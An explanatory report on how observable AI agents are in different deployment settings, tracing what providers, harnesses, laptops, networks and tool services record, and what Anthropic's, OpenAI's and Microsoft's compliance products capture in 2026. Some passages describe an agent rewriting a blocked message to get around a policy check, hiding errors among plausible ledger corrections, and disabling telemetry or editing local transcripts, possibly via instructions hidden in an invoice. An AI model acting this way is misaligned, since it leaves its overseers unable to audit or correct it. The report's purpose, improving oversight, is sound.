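# Choosing where to deploy an AI agent by how observable it will be

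## What makes one place to run an agent more observable than another?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a company's files. Companies give agents work that employees used to do, from writing software to keeping accounts, and often let them run for long periods without a person checking each step. Later, an auditor or a manager who has found a mistake may need to know what the agent did. Whether they can find out depends a good deal on where the agent ran, because different products and machines keep different records.

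People who delegate a task have always tended to know less about how it is going than whoever performs it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the economic theory of this problem, principal-agent theory, to AI. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines what information would close that gap and who could collect it. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and most later work on the subject starts from this paper or covers the same ground.

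### One task in four places

Suppose a company wants an agent to reconcile a supplier's invoices. The agent has to compare each invoice with its purchase order, find the mismatches, correct the ledger and draft an email to the supplier. The same model could do this in at least four places.

In a web chat, an accounts clerk uploads the invoices through a browser and reads the answer. The provider, which makes or serves the model, runs everything on its own servers. The clerk types the corrections into the ledger, so the agent changes nothing in the company's systems.

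A desktop agent is an app that the clerk installs and points at a folder of invoices. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sells one called Cowork. *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security, reports that since July 2026 Cowork's sandbox, the walled-off space where the agent's commands run, has been on Anthropic's infrastructure by default rather than on the laptop. Existing desktop deployments can still run the sandbox locally.

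Someone on the finance team who writes code might prefer a command line tool such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They type the request into a terminal, and the agent reads files and runs scripts on their machine. Or the company's own software can send the invoices to the model through an API, which lets one program call another, with no person present.

Each of these is a surface, the product or interface through which someone uses the agent. The execution environment is the machine where the agent's actions run, and as Cowork shows, you can't infer it from the surface. The harness is the software between the model and the machine. It passes the model its context, runs the tool calls it requests and returns the results. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work. In an API integration, the deployer usually supplies the harness and can choose an environment for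 each tool. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a terminal tool that executes in the customer's own environment and a code execution tool that runs in containers, whose data can remain for up to 30 days. An invoice agent could run the same script with either tool, but a different party would hold the evidence in each case.

### A record is not yet a catch

Observability here means how complete a record an agent's activity leaves in a given place, who can read that record, and how soon. It differs from monitorability, which concerns what a reader could work out from the evidence.

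The *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it works as intended, based on its actions, its outputs and any other available evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report published the same day, judges monitorability more directly, by how well someone can catch an agent that misbehaves. This is usually done with a monitor, a program that reads the agent's activity and flags what looks wrong. The monitor is now commonly a language model too, and it may read the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts) or both.

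A monitor can miss misbehavior even where an agent is highly observable. An invoice agent might leave a full log of four hundred ledger corrections, all plausible, including three made to hide an earlier error, and a monitor with the whole log might still miss those three. For a similar reason, Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring will carry over to AI agents, which work at great speed and scale and make decisions that are hard to interpret. Still, a monitor cannot flag an action that never reaches it. Richer evidence also helps. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, found that a weak monitor watching a stronger agent did better once it could read the agent's chain of thought. The place where an agent runs therefore limits what anyone can catch there, and how much of that a monitor catches depends on the model and the monitor.

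### Five properties of a record

Records differ in coverage, content, retention, timeliness and resistance to tampering. A place can do well on four of these and fail on the one that matters in a particular dispute. The closest published treatment is *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which lists what must be true of a system before an audit can reach a defensible verdict. Most of its list corresponds to this one.

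Coverage is the share of an agent's activity that reaches a given log or monitor. It often depends on settings and on how people access the agent. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork can stream its activity to a customer's monitoring system only after an administrator configures a destination. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes an August 2026 beta that extended the company's transcript service to Claude Code in the terminal and the desktop app, but not on the web.

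Logs also have to cover failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that drafts an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and then gets a person's approval. If the log holds only the final email, the run looks clean, even though the agent may have rewritten the message to get around the policy. They also raise a problem they don't solve, which is that unless the software marks the beginning and end of each phase, a gap in the log could mean either that nothing happened or that something happened and wasn't recorded.

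A log entry can exist but lack the information an auditor needs. In another example from Nian and colleagues, an agent queries a database and the log records the call but not the query or the data returned. They therefore measure content separately from coverage, as the fraction of required fields that an auditor can recover for each action. They also state the problem formally. Checking a rule π may require a set of fields F, such as the amount, payee and approver of a payment. If any field in F is missing from every logged step that could bear on the rule, the verdict is a third value, ⊥ (undecidable), rather than "comply" or "violate". Nian and colleagues concede that this result is not deep, but it is useful to a buyer because it means that ten thousand logged payments cannot show whether a manager approved the large ones if the log has no approval field. Similarly, when one agent hands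 a job to another, a log that names only the second agent does not show who started the chain.

How long a record needs to last depends on how slowly the harm appears. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that finds, interviews and hires staff over a long period; a bias in its choices might become visible only when somebody compares results across many companies. Retention periods vary widely even within one vendor's products. Anthropic keeps batch-processing data for 29 days, code execution data for up to 30, and transcripts from its hosted agent service until the customer deletes them. Activity Feed records are kept for six years, but Anthropic describes the feed's events for enterprise customers as logins, administrators' actions and configuration changes. A company that discovers a misdirected payment at its year-end audit could well learn who signed in on the day of the payment but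 not what the agent did.

The framework from Nian and colleagues is a poor guide to how quickly a deployment will reveal violations. They measure the delay between a violation and the moment an auditor establishes it, but only as a diagnostic, so a system can count as auditable however long the delay. That is reasonable for investigating past violations, but it does not help a company that wants to stop a payment before it leaves the bank. Chan and colleagues note that real-time monitoring needs no stored log, and compare it to a filter in a messaging app that deletes harmful texts on arrival without keeping a chat history. However, live checks find only what somebody can recognise on the spot, such as a breach of a spending limit, and finding a slow pattern across hundreds of invoices requires a log.

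Resistance to tampering matters most where the agent, or whoever runs it, can reach the log. Nian and colleagues grade it on four levels:

- no protection, so that anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed
- append-only, where nobody can delete or reorder entries
- hash-chained, where each entry carries a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so that changing one breaks all the later links
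- signed, where a third party can check the record without trusting the system that made it

Only two of the approaches surveyed offered tamper-evident records of any kind. Added delay does not explain this very well. The survey cites a tool that vets each call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained entry, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes a second or more to respond. *Notarized Agents* (2026) argues that signing at the source is not enough. Commercial tracing products collect their evidence from inside the agent's own process or its operator's infrastructure, so an operator with something to hide can rewrite the trace before the agent's owner sees it. The paper proposes that the service receiving the agent's request sign a receipt, using keys that the agent never holds. In the invoice case, the bank would sign a receipt for the payment instruction.

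### Three watchers

How observable a place is depends on who is observing. The deployer wants to supervise its own work. The provider wants to detect misuse of its model and faults in it. Outsiders, such as auditors, regulators and the people an agent affects, want to hold both the deployer and the provider accountable.

Auditors and the people affected by an agent's actions need different records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that auditors see policy versions, the scope of the agent's credentials, the model and harness versions, and any overrides. An affected person would see only the action that concerned them, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the remedy. The supplier in the invoice example should not see the whole ledger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly asks that "authorised parties" be able to reconstruct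 actions. It asks developers to build logging that captures tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, and deployers to configure and protect that logging.

Zero data retention (ZDR) is the clearest example of how much more one party can observe than another. Under ZDR, the provider does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's outputs after processing them. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* explains that the model processes Claude Code sessions in real time and that Anthropic stores nothing after returning the response, except where the law requires it or where it needs the data to combat misuse. It may hold a flagged session for up to two years. Anthropic also turns off certain features that depend on stored prompts. The customer deploying the agent can still log everything on its own machines, which gives it a full record of the session while the provider has almost none.

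Conversely, if an employee does the invoices through a personal account, the company's ZDR arrangement does not apply, and the provider may well hold the whole conversation while the employer has no transcript it can request.

| Where the agent runs | What the deployer can read | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Web chat on an enterprise plan | Chats and files, on request | The same content, for as long as the organisation's retention policy sets |
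| Claude Code under ZDR | Whatever it logs itself | Nothing after the reply, apart from legal and misuse exceptions |
| An employee's personal account | Only traces on its own devices and network | Conversations, under the consumer retention policy |
| A downloaded model on the company's servers | Anything it chooses to log | Nothing |

A company may also keep records that no person ordinarily reads. For certain customers with special retention terms, OpenAI may hold content in encrypted abuse-monitoring logs that it excludes from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

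Outsiders are in the weakest position in every row of the table, since they see only what someone chooses to show them or what a law requires. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act relies largely on reports that companies file before a product reaches the market. Those reports may be accurate when filed but miss what agents later do in use. One alternative is access by invitation, which lasts only as long as the developer allows it. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside an AI developer and test its claims about its monitors, and the first claim they list is coverage.

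### When nobody stands in the middle

Chan and colleagues proposed three measures in 2024 to make AI agents more observable. An agent identifier shows the other party that it is dealing with an AI agent and, if the design allows, which one. It might be a watermark on an image or a short header on a request to a bank, and it can link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's goals, permissions and the people answerable for it. Real-time monitoring flags bad behaviour as it occurs and can block it. Activity logs record inputs and outputs for later investigation, with more detail where the risk is higher.

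All of this assumes that a company runs the agent and serves it to users. Chan and colleagues call that company the "deployer", although in the terms used above it is closer to the provider. Because it runs the system, inputs and outputs pass through it by default, and it can attach identifiers, monitor and log without anyone else's help.

Decentralised deployment removes the intermediary. A user can download a model and run it on rented or private hardware, or assemble an agent from several companies' systems, none of which looks significant alone. Chan and colleagues note that a malicious user could choose decentralised deployment to avoid detection. They suggest two substitutes for the intermediary. Companies that rent out computing power could ask their largest customers for proof that visibility measures are in place, and the services that agents need could refuse agents without identifiers.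 Both are weaker than an intermediary, because small deployments would escape the first and an agent can get past the second by using a website as a person would. The substitutes also pose privacy risks and could concentrate power in a few firms.

However, a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers (the last row of the table) controls the harness, the machine and the log, and can keep a fuller record than any vendor would sell it. Decentralisation prevents the provider from observing the agent and makes outsiders depend on the deployer's goodwill, but the deployer need not lose any visibility. No single ranking of places by observability will therefore hold for every observer.

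Two of the three measures have since become ordinary guidance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists execution-chain logs and persistent agent IDs as foundational controls, and notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires the logging. Decentralised agents are still harder to observe. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) draws much the same contrast between closed systems, whose developers own the logs, and open networks of agents, where nobody has a central view.

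An organisation choosing a product, a vendor or an execution environment must therefore decide how much weight to give the quality of the record relative to price, capability, privacy and convenience. The company with the invoices may reasonably care most about what it can see itself and hardly at all about what the provider can see.

AI companies face a different question, which is whether to offer their riskiest capabilities only where somebody can observe the use, because the harms that worry them can come from the customer. Anthropic has moved some way toward this. It classes its Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 models as Covered Models, which require data retention by default. Where its policies bar a zero-data-retention (ZDR) customer from using these models, Anthropic's servers reject the request, whatever the settings on the customer's machine.

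## How does an agent's action become a record, and where does it get lost?

Suppose the invoice agent is working on a finance employee's laptop. The employee types "fix the mismatch on invoice 1187". The agent edits a line in a ledger file, then sends the same correction to an outside accounting service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The July release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, so this is an ordinary way for an agent to reach an outside system.

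The provider's servers, the harness, the laptop, the network and the accounting service could each keep a record, but each handles only part of the job.

### What each layer can record

The provider's servers handle only text: the prompt, the edit the model asked for and whatever the harness reported back. If the agent instead runs an existing script, the provider receives only the command and anything the script printed. For example, if the script rewrites forty ledger lines and prints only "done", the provider has no record of the changes to those lines. The provider can know more only where it also hosts the execution environment.

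The harness has the fullest account of the agent's side of the job. It also checks whether each tool request is permitted, so it is usually the only layer that has the instruction, the action and the permission together. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, Claude Code's record of a tool call includes whether permission came from a configured rule, a custom script or the user, and whether the user's approval was temporary or permanent. An auditor can therefore distinguish a correction that an employee approved from one that a standing rule allowed. But the harness has little information about what happens inside the other programs it starts. For last year's script, it can log the command, the outcome and the printed output, but not the forty lines, which the provider also misses.

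The laptop's operating system, or a security tool running on it, can record which programs start, which files they write and which connections they open. That includes the script's writes to the ledger but not the prompt that led to them. Because the agent usually runs under the employee's login, its edit can look the same as one the employee made by hand. A record of which program started which can help tell them apart, since a write by something the harness launched probably came from the agent. In a vendor's cloud, this layer belongs to the vendor, and the deployer may have no access to it.

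The file edit never leaves the laptop, so the network has no record of it. A firewall typically logs only the destination, time and data volume of the call to the accounting service, because encryption hides the rest. A company can learn more by routing traffic through a gateway that can decrypt it. According to the Model Context Protocol's release candidate notes, the latest MCP version requires each web request to carry the operation and tool name in its headers, and servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match. A gateway can then log that an agent called a tool named "update_invoice", for example, without parsing the message. A proposal from Kube Agentic Networking, a project for the server-management system Kubernetes, would also pass along an identifier for the user who delegated authority to the agent.

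The accounting service's log is the best record of what changed in its books. It can hold the old amount, the new amount, the time and the login or API key used. If the agent used the employee's credentials, the log shows the employee's login and no sign of an agent. MCP requests carry the name and version of the client software, but the client supplies these itself, and a system behind the MCP server may never receive them. The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 would let the log show that an agent was involved, if services requested them.

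### Events, traces and spans

An investigator with all five records still has to work out which entries belong to the same job. Matching them by time may work for one agent when little else is running, but not for twenty agents correcting ledgers at once, so software attaches identifiers to the entries.

An event is a time-stamped entry for a single occurrence. Claude Code can emit one when a prompt arrives, when it calls the model, when a person or a rule decides on a tool request, and when a tool finishes. Each of these events carries a "prompt.id", so filtering on one value returns all the events that followed from that prompt. A "tool_use_id" identifies a single tool call, and a "request_id" identifies a single call to Anthropic's servers.

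A trace adds structure. It consists of spans, each covering one operation from start to finish. Every span has its own ID, the ID of the span that started it, and a trace ID that it shares with the rest of the job, so a program can rebuild the whole job as a tree. In Claude Code the tree for invoice 1187 would look roughly like this:

```
prompt: fix the mismatch on invoice 1187
├─ call to the model
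├─ tool: edit the ledger file
│   ├─ wait for permission
│   └─ execution
├─ call to the model
└─ tool: update_invoice
    ├─ wait for permission
    ├─ execution
    └─ the accounting server's own span, if it joins the trace
```

The time taken to approve a request is useful evidence. If a long list of corrections was approved in half a second, probably nobody read it.

A trace continues into another system only if the trace ID travels with the request. The W3C Trace Context web standard defines a field, "traceparent", to carry the ID. With tracing on, Claude Code adds this field to requests to Anthropic's servers and to web-based MCP servers, and passes it to the shell commands it runs. By default it stops doing so when a company routes model traffic through its own proxy, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise. The company could then lose the link between its records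 until somebody changes a setting. Shell commands also don't receive the address of the company's log collector, so a program that the agent starts may have the right trace ID but nowhere to send its spans.

### OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions

Claude Code exports all of this through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for producing and sending telemetry. The standard also defines "semantic conventions", or agreed names for the fields. For example, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming the span for a model call after the operation and the model. Without agreed names, a rule that searches for payments by tool name will miss payments in any product that stores the tool name under a different label.

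OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover events, metrics, model calls and agents, and all of them still have the status "Development". According to the database company Greptime (2026), one version renamed the provider field and changed how chat history appears, the MCP conventions arrived two versions later, and in May there was no public timeline for a stable release. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved the conventions into their own repository in June so that they could change on a separate schedule. That repository had no official release by 21 August.

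OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* makes its newest version opt-in, so software that already follows an older version keeps emitting it by default and existing dashboards don't break. Two products can therefore both support OpenTelemetry and label the same action differently. There are also older rival schemes, such as OpenInference, which the Kubernetes proposal would translate as the data passes through. These differences are a nuisance more than a loss, because a company can rename fields afterwards as long as the content is there.

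### Telemetry and audit logs

Telemetry and an audit log may contain the same events, but they serve different purposes. Operators use telemetry to notice faults, delays and costs, and they can tolerate a few missing events. An audit log has to support a claim about a particular action months later. If the claim is that something did *not* happen, the reader needs to be confident that the log is complete.

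Claude Code's telemetry can omit parts of what the agent did. Even with detailed logging on, its tool-result events shorten any argument longer than 512 characters and limit the full set to about 4,000. Traces can hold more, up to 60 KB per item by default, but they capture a tool's output only when the call succeeds. Event numbers start again whenever the program restarts, so an investigator can't rely on out-of-order numbers alone to find missing events. Anthropic also warns that its transcript format changes between versions, so any update can break a company's script for matching events to transcripts.

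These are reasonable choices for telemetry. A company can build an audit log from it by copying the events to storage that neither the agent nor the employee can alter, setting a retention period, and comparing the events with a log from another layer, such as the accounting service's. The company still cannot recover anything the harness never sent.

### What the Model Context Protocol leaves out

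Many agents reach outside systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but its current version, dated 28 July 2026, adds no audit log that could serve as a common record. That version also begins to retire MCP's existing logging feature. The protocol's roadmap, updated in November, puts the next version at 30 March 2027.

Model Context Protocol's logging feature lets a server send the client messages graded by severity. It was always a weak basis for an audit, because the server decides what to report and, under the specification, must not send log messages unless the client's request asks for them. The reasons given in Model Context Protocol's proposal to retire the feature were that mature logging tools already do the job better and that it was worth too little for the complexity it added. It will keep working for now. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026),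 the earliest version that could remove it is the first one released on or after 28 July 2027.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project points developers to OpenTelemetry or, for servers that run locally, to a program's ordinary error output. MCP's *Logging*, a guide for Python developers, states directly that neither is a replacement within the protocol. With the method the guide recommends, log lines stay with whoever operates the server. If the accounting vendor runs the MCP server, the company with the invoices has to ask the vendor for the logs.

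The same release improved tracing by standardizing the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers in MCP messages. According to Model Context Protocol's proposal for this change, traces would break at the boundary between systems if developers each chose their own names. The official Python SDK creates a span for every message a server handles, but Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry* notes that nobody collects those spans until the operator installs an exporter. Client and server spans link automatically only when both sides use the SDK.

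Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (September 2026) criticises the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging. The criticism holds for logging but is a little harsh for tracing, since there is now a standard way to pass a trace ID along, although neither side has to keep the trace. The MCP tools specification makes only one recommendation on auditing, that clients "SHOULD" log tool usage, and gives no format, list of fields or retention period.

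The July release also removed the session ID that a server could use to group a client's requests. The change makes large services easier to run, because any server can now answer any request. Operators who relied on session IDs to reconstruct what an agent did need another way to link requests, such as the trace ID or an identifier that a tool returns and the model passes back on later calls. The tool's identifier is passed as an argument, so any log that omits content will omit it too.

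In their March 2026 roadmap, MCP's maintainers listed audit trails first among the difficulties that enterprises run into. They expected most solutions to be optional extensions, so that the base protocol would stay light. By August, they reported that enterprise work had gone mainly into authorization, which lets a company decide which agents may reach which systems. The November roadmap makes agent identity a priority but lists no audit log. There is a case for keeping the protocol small, but for now each deployer has to arrange its own record of what agents do through MCP.

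### How records go missing

Some records exist only on the machine where the agent ran. A harness may save its session history to a laptop's disk, and unless the company copies it elsewhere, an investigator needs the laptop to read it. Replacing the laptop or running an automatic clean-up can destroy the only full account of the job.

Other records arrive without their content. Agent products often export only metadata unless an administrator asks for more, partly because prompts can contain salaries, passwords or customers' details. The event for the ledger edit might then show that an edit succeeded in 40 milliseconds with an input of 612 bytes, but not which amount changed.

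The agent's reasoning is especially likely to be missing from the record. Claude Code leaves the model's thinking out of its response events and redacts earlier thinking from its logs of raw requests. Even recorded reasoning may become less useful. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews and concludes that the foundations of current oversight, including readable chains of thought, are likely to erode without intervention. Investigators would then depend more on records of what the agent did.

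Companies with a lot of traffic often save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. Suppose a company keeps a random 10% and an agent makes three improper corrections, each in a separate trace. The chance that at least one of those traces is kept is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Some systems instead keep the traces that contain errors or delays, but that doesn't help much here, because an improper correction that the ledger accepts produces no error.

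Delegated work can fall outside the trace. When one Claude Code agent starts another inside the same session, the second agent's spans sit under the first one's, which Anthropic describes as a single trace of the whole delegation chain. When a separate service or a timer starts an agent, the launching software has to pass on the trace ID to keep the agent's work in the same trace. Claude Code accepts an incoming ID in automated sessions but ignores it in interactive ones, to avoid joining an unrelated trace by accident. It also logs a "user prompt" event for turns it starts on its own, such as scheduled work, so the event does not prove that a person asked for anything.

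Shared credentials hide which actor took an action. According to MCP's November roadmap, existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived tokens. If three finance agents use the same key, the accounting service identifies all three by the same name. The same can happen in the harness. Claude Tag lets people use Claude by tagging it in Slack. In its channel sessions, the agent works under an identity that the whole organisation shares, and Anthropic advises customers not to rely on the user fields to identify who tagged it.

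Records of the same action expire at different times. Suppose the provider keeps the conversation for 30 days, the company keeps its telemetry for 90, and the accounting service keeps its log for seven years. Four months later, an auditor can establish that the amount on invoice 1187 changed and which key changed it, but can no longer establish what the employee asked for. An explanation that needs all three records is possible only for the first 30 days.

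Exports can also fail quietly. A Cowork customer can save a collector address that works for sessions on employees' devices but doesn't meet the requirements for cloud sessions. According to Anthropic's Cowork monitoring guide, the cloud sessions then send no events to that address. The dashboard still shows events from employees' devices, so an administrator may not notice that the cloud events are missing. Running a known task in each environment and checking that its events arrive would catch this.

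Finally, an agent on a laptop often has the employee's permissions, which let it alter a local transcript as easily as the ledger. It may also be able to prevent new records. In Claude Code, a settings file in a project's folder can switch off a telemetry signal unless an administrator or the environment has already set that option. An agent with write access to the folder might change the file by mistake or because of instructions hidden in an invoice. Managing settings centrally and quickly copying records to another machine reduce the risk. A record at the accounting service also helps, as long as the agent's credentials don't let it edit that record.

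The table shows what an investigator could expect to find for invoice 1187 if each layer kept the records it reasonably can.

| Layer | The instruction | The change to the file | The change at the accounting service | The person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's servers | Full text, until retention ends | The edit requested and the result reported | The request and the reply, as the harness reported them | The account or API key |
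| Harness | Full text, if content capture is on | The edit, but not what a separate script did | The tool call and the reply | The user, and how permission came about |
| Laptop | Nothing, unless a local transcript survives | Which program wrote to the file, and when | A connection to the service | Whoever was logged in |
| Network | Nothing, unless a gateway decrypts model traffic | Nothing | Destination, time and volume; the tool name if a gateway decrypts the call | The device, or a user ID if the software passes one on |
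| Accounting service | Nothing | Nothing | The old and new amounts | The owner of the credential, who may not have made the change |

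## What do today's agent products record, and what do they miss?

Which of these records a company has depends on the vendor, the plan it pays for and the settings an administrator chose. Vendors also change their logging every few months, so any claim about it needs a date. During 2026, Anthropic's Cowork, the desktop agent in the invoice example, gained a central transcript that Enterprise customers can retrieve.

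### Claude Cowork, January to November 2026

Anthropic's *Claude Code and new admin controls for business plans* (2025) introduced the Compliance API in August 2025, before Anthropic had Cowork. The API lets a customer's security or legal staff retrieve usage data and the content of employees' conversations with Claude.

Cowork came out on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for individual subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the Enterprise plans that companies could buy online from 12 February included it. The Compliance API did not yet cover it. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, in a copy archived on 27 March 2026, warned that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. Conversation history stayed on each employee's computer, where administrators could not manage or export it. The page told organisations that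 needed audit trails, "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads." Cowork was on by default, and administrators could switch it on or off only for the whole organisation. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, a notice from February 2026, gives the missing logs as the most critical reason for keeping it off.

In March, customers could already use OpenTelemetry to track usage, costs and tool activity. Anthropic added more telemetry when Cowork became generally available on 9 April. *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* lists events for tool calls, files read or modified, and whether each action was approved manually or automatically. The current help page still warns that the OpenTelemetry export doesn't replace audit logging for compliance.

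The transcripts arrived in August. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date each step:

- On 3 August the Compliance API began to return Cowork sessions started on the web or in the mobile app, in beta.
- On 11 August it added Cowork and Claude Code sessions that run on employees' own machines, also in beta.
- On 26 August coverage of both products left beta.

Enterprise customers had access to Cowork for about six months before they could retrieve the transcript of a session on an employee's laptop. Cowork was generally available for the last four of those months.

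The Compliance API doesn't list sessions that ended before capture began, according to Anthropic's undated *Retrieve session transcripts*, which describes the API version released on 21 October 2026. If the finance team used Cowork to correct the ledger in March, the only transcript is on the employee's laptop, provided the company still has the laptop.

### What a transcript contains

A Compliance API transcript contains the employee's prompts, Claude's replies, the tool calls and the text the tools returned. For a session on a laptop, Anthropic assembles the transcript from the requests the app sends to Anthropic's servers and installs nothing on the machine. Like any provider-side record, the transcript therefore misses whatever a script does without printing it.

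The transcript also omits some of what reaches Anthropic's servers, including the model's thinking, the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation) and the configuration of any MCP servers. It replaces images and PDFs with placeholders, which could matter a great deal for invoices. If the employee attached the supplier's invoice as a PDF, an auditor can read the correction but has to find the invoice in the company's own files. A placeholder also replaces the output of Anthropic's code execution tool, although the code remains. By default, the API cuts each tool input and each text result at 10,000 bytes, and a reader has to request the longer version, which can run to about 1 MiB.

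Other gaps depend on how the session went. If the employee cancels a reply partway through, the transcript leaves it out, including any words that had already appeared on the screen. In a long session, the harness may compress the earlier conversation into a summary, and the transcript marks where this happened. It also flags any assistant message in the app-supplied history that Anthropic couldn't match to a reply it had captured. This flag can help reveal whether somebody added a message to the history and passed it off as the model's.

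Investigators can also miss sessions because of how they search. Searching cloud sessions by employee returns only those the employee owns. Each cloud run of a scheduled Cowork task belongs to an agent identity, so a nightly reconciliation that an accounts clerk set up would not appear under the clerk's name. The run's record may identify the person who initiated it, but no field holds the task's name or schedule. Laptop sessions can't be filtered by employee, so the investigator has to list every session from the period and pick out the employee's.

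When an investigator requests a particular laptop session, the API gives the same "not found" reply whether the session never existed, its records have expired, zero data retention (ZDR) applied, or the investigator's key doesn't have access to that part of the organisation. Nian and colleagues left this problem of unexplained gaps unsolved.

Regular exports can also permanently skip a session if each export starts exactly where the previous one ended. New activity usually becomes available within minutes, not immediately, so the session's last call may still be processing when an export runs. Anthropic advises customers to overlap the exports by a few minutes and remove the duplicates.

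Because of that delay, and because the customer has to fetch them, the transcripts are better suited to investigations than to stopping a payment. Anthropic sells a faster check called inference hooks, which came out of beta for Enterprise customers on 20 October. Claude holds each prompt covered by a hook until the customer's own security server allows or denies it, and the Compliance API's Activity Feed records every denial. Hooks can keep a prohibited request from reaching the model, but a company that wants to block the payment itself still needs a control at the bank or in the accounting service.

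Work done on a laptop may leave a more durable transcript than work done in Anthropic's cloud. Anthropic keeps transcripts of laptop sessions for six years, unless the organisation has set its own period. Organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, get no more than 30 days. Cloud sessions have no default retention period, but a session that Claude started from a chat disappears when somebody deletes the chat. For Claude Tag, the Slack product, deleting the Slack channel also deletes the transcripts, and Anthropic tells customers to export what they need first.

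### Sessions outside the Compliance API

Depending on its plan and setup, a company using the same agent may get no transcript through the Compliance API. The API isn't available on the Team plan. On the Enterprise plan, it leaves out Claude Code sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud and sessions under zero data retention. It also leaves out Claude Code sessions when the user signs in with a developer's API key or reaches the model through another company's cloud platform (Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry).

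The exclusion for API keys is easy to overlook. If a programmer on the finance team ran Claude Code on the same ledger with a company login on Monday and an API key on Tuesday, the Compliance API would return only Monday's session. An administrator who has read that the Compliance API "covers Claude Code" would have no reason to suspect that Tuesday's session is missing.

Companies that run the Claude desktop app through an outside cloud platform face a similar limit. According to Anthropic, the app then sends prompts and files only to the platform the company has configured and stores the conversation only on the local machine. This description doesn't cover the cloud platforms' own logs, which may be adequate, but a customer has to check them separately.

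Many companies build their own agents on the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers. Anthropic extended the Compliance API to these customers on 30 March 2026 (*Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API*). The extension covers administration more than the agents' work. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, it provides events such as new API keys, membership changes and file downloads, but does not provide prompts or responses. If the invoice agent runs inside the company's own software, that software has to record the agent's work.

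Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced on 14 October that developers can export traces of direct calls to the model and of sessions in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service. The hosted service also keeps its own full transcripts, so a Platform customer can have them even though the Compliance API returns none.

Anthropic's published list of audit log events includes sign-ins, invitations, file uploads and the creation of conversations, but no tool calls. An export covers the past 180 days and identifies chats and projects by number, without their titles or content. On 24 September, Anthropic removed file names, project document names and artifact titles from the Activity Feed, including from events recorded earlier. A reader who has a key with permission to read users' data can still look up a name from its identifier, but the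 lookup may well fail if the company has since deleted the file.

Companies on the Team plan have to rely mainly on OpenTelemetry. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the export contains only metadata unless the company installs a policy on its devices to add content. Sessions started on the web or in the mobile app export only metadata even with the policy installed.

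Some older versions of the desktop app send prompts, replies and tool inputs if nobody has set the policy, then switch to sending only metadata when they update. A company might be collecting employees' prompts without having decided to, or might come to depend on them and then lose them in a routine update.

For Cowork sessions on laptops, Anthropic is testing a feature that lets a company run its own security sensor inside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The sensor can report activity that never reaches the model, so it could help when a script changes the ledger and prints only "done". The feature doesn't work for cloud sessions.

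### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's Compliance Platform serves a similar purpose for ChatGPT and is available to Enterprise and Edu (university and school) customers. Its help page gives only a relative date, but the text is probably from spring 2026 because it describes a change due on 5 June 2026 as upcoming.

The platform has two parts. One is a stream of log events that OpenAI calls immutable and append-only. The other answers queries about the current state of the workspace, such as which items exist. This separation makes sense for an audit, because a query about the current state can't show what somebody deleted last week.

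OpenAI keeps the log events for only 30 days and tells customers who need them longer to download them continuously. A company that discovers an old bad payment at year-end will have the evidence only if it set up that download months earlier. Anthropic keeps laptop transcripts for six years, which is much safer for a customer with no archive of its own but makes little difference to one that already copies everything into its own storage.

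OpenAI's help page describes the data as coming from a ChatGPT workspace. The page doesn't mention Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a buyer can't tell from it whether OpenAI logs individual tool calls.

Microsoft sells an agent with a confusingly similar name, Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork. Customers oversee it through Purview, Microsoft's set of tools for data security and compliance. Microsoft explains in an undated guide that it documents this agent separately from the rest of Copilot because long tasks across several apps can behave differently and support different features. A company that has checked the logging of ordinary Copilot therefore has to check Copilot Cowork's logging separately.

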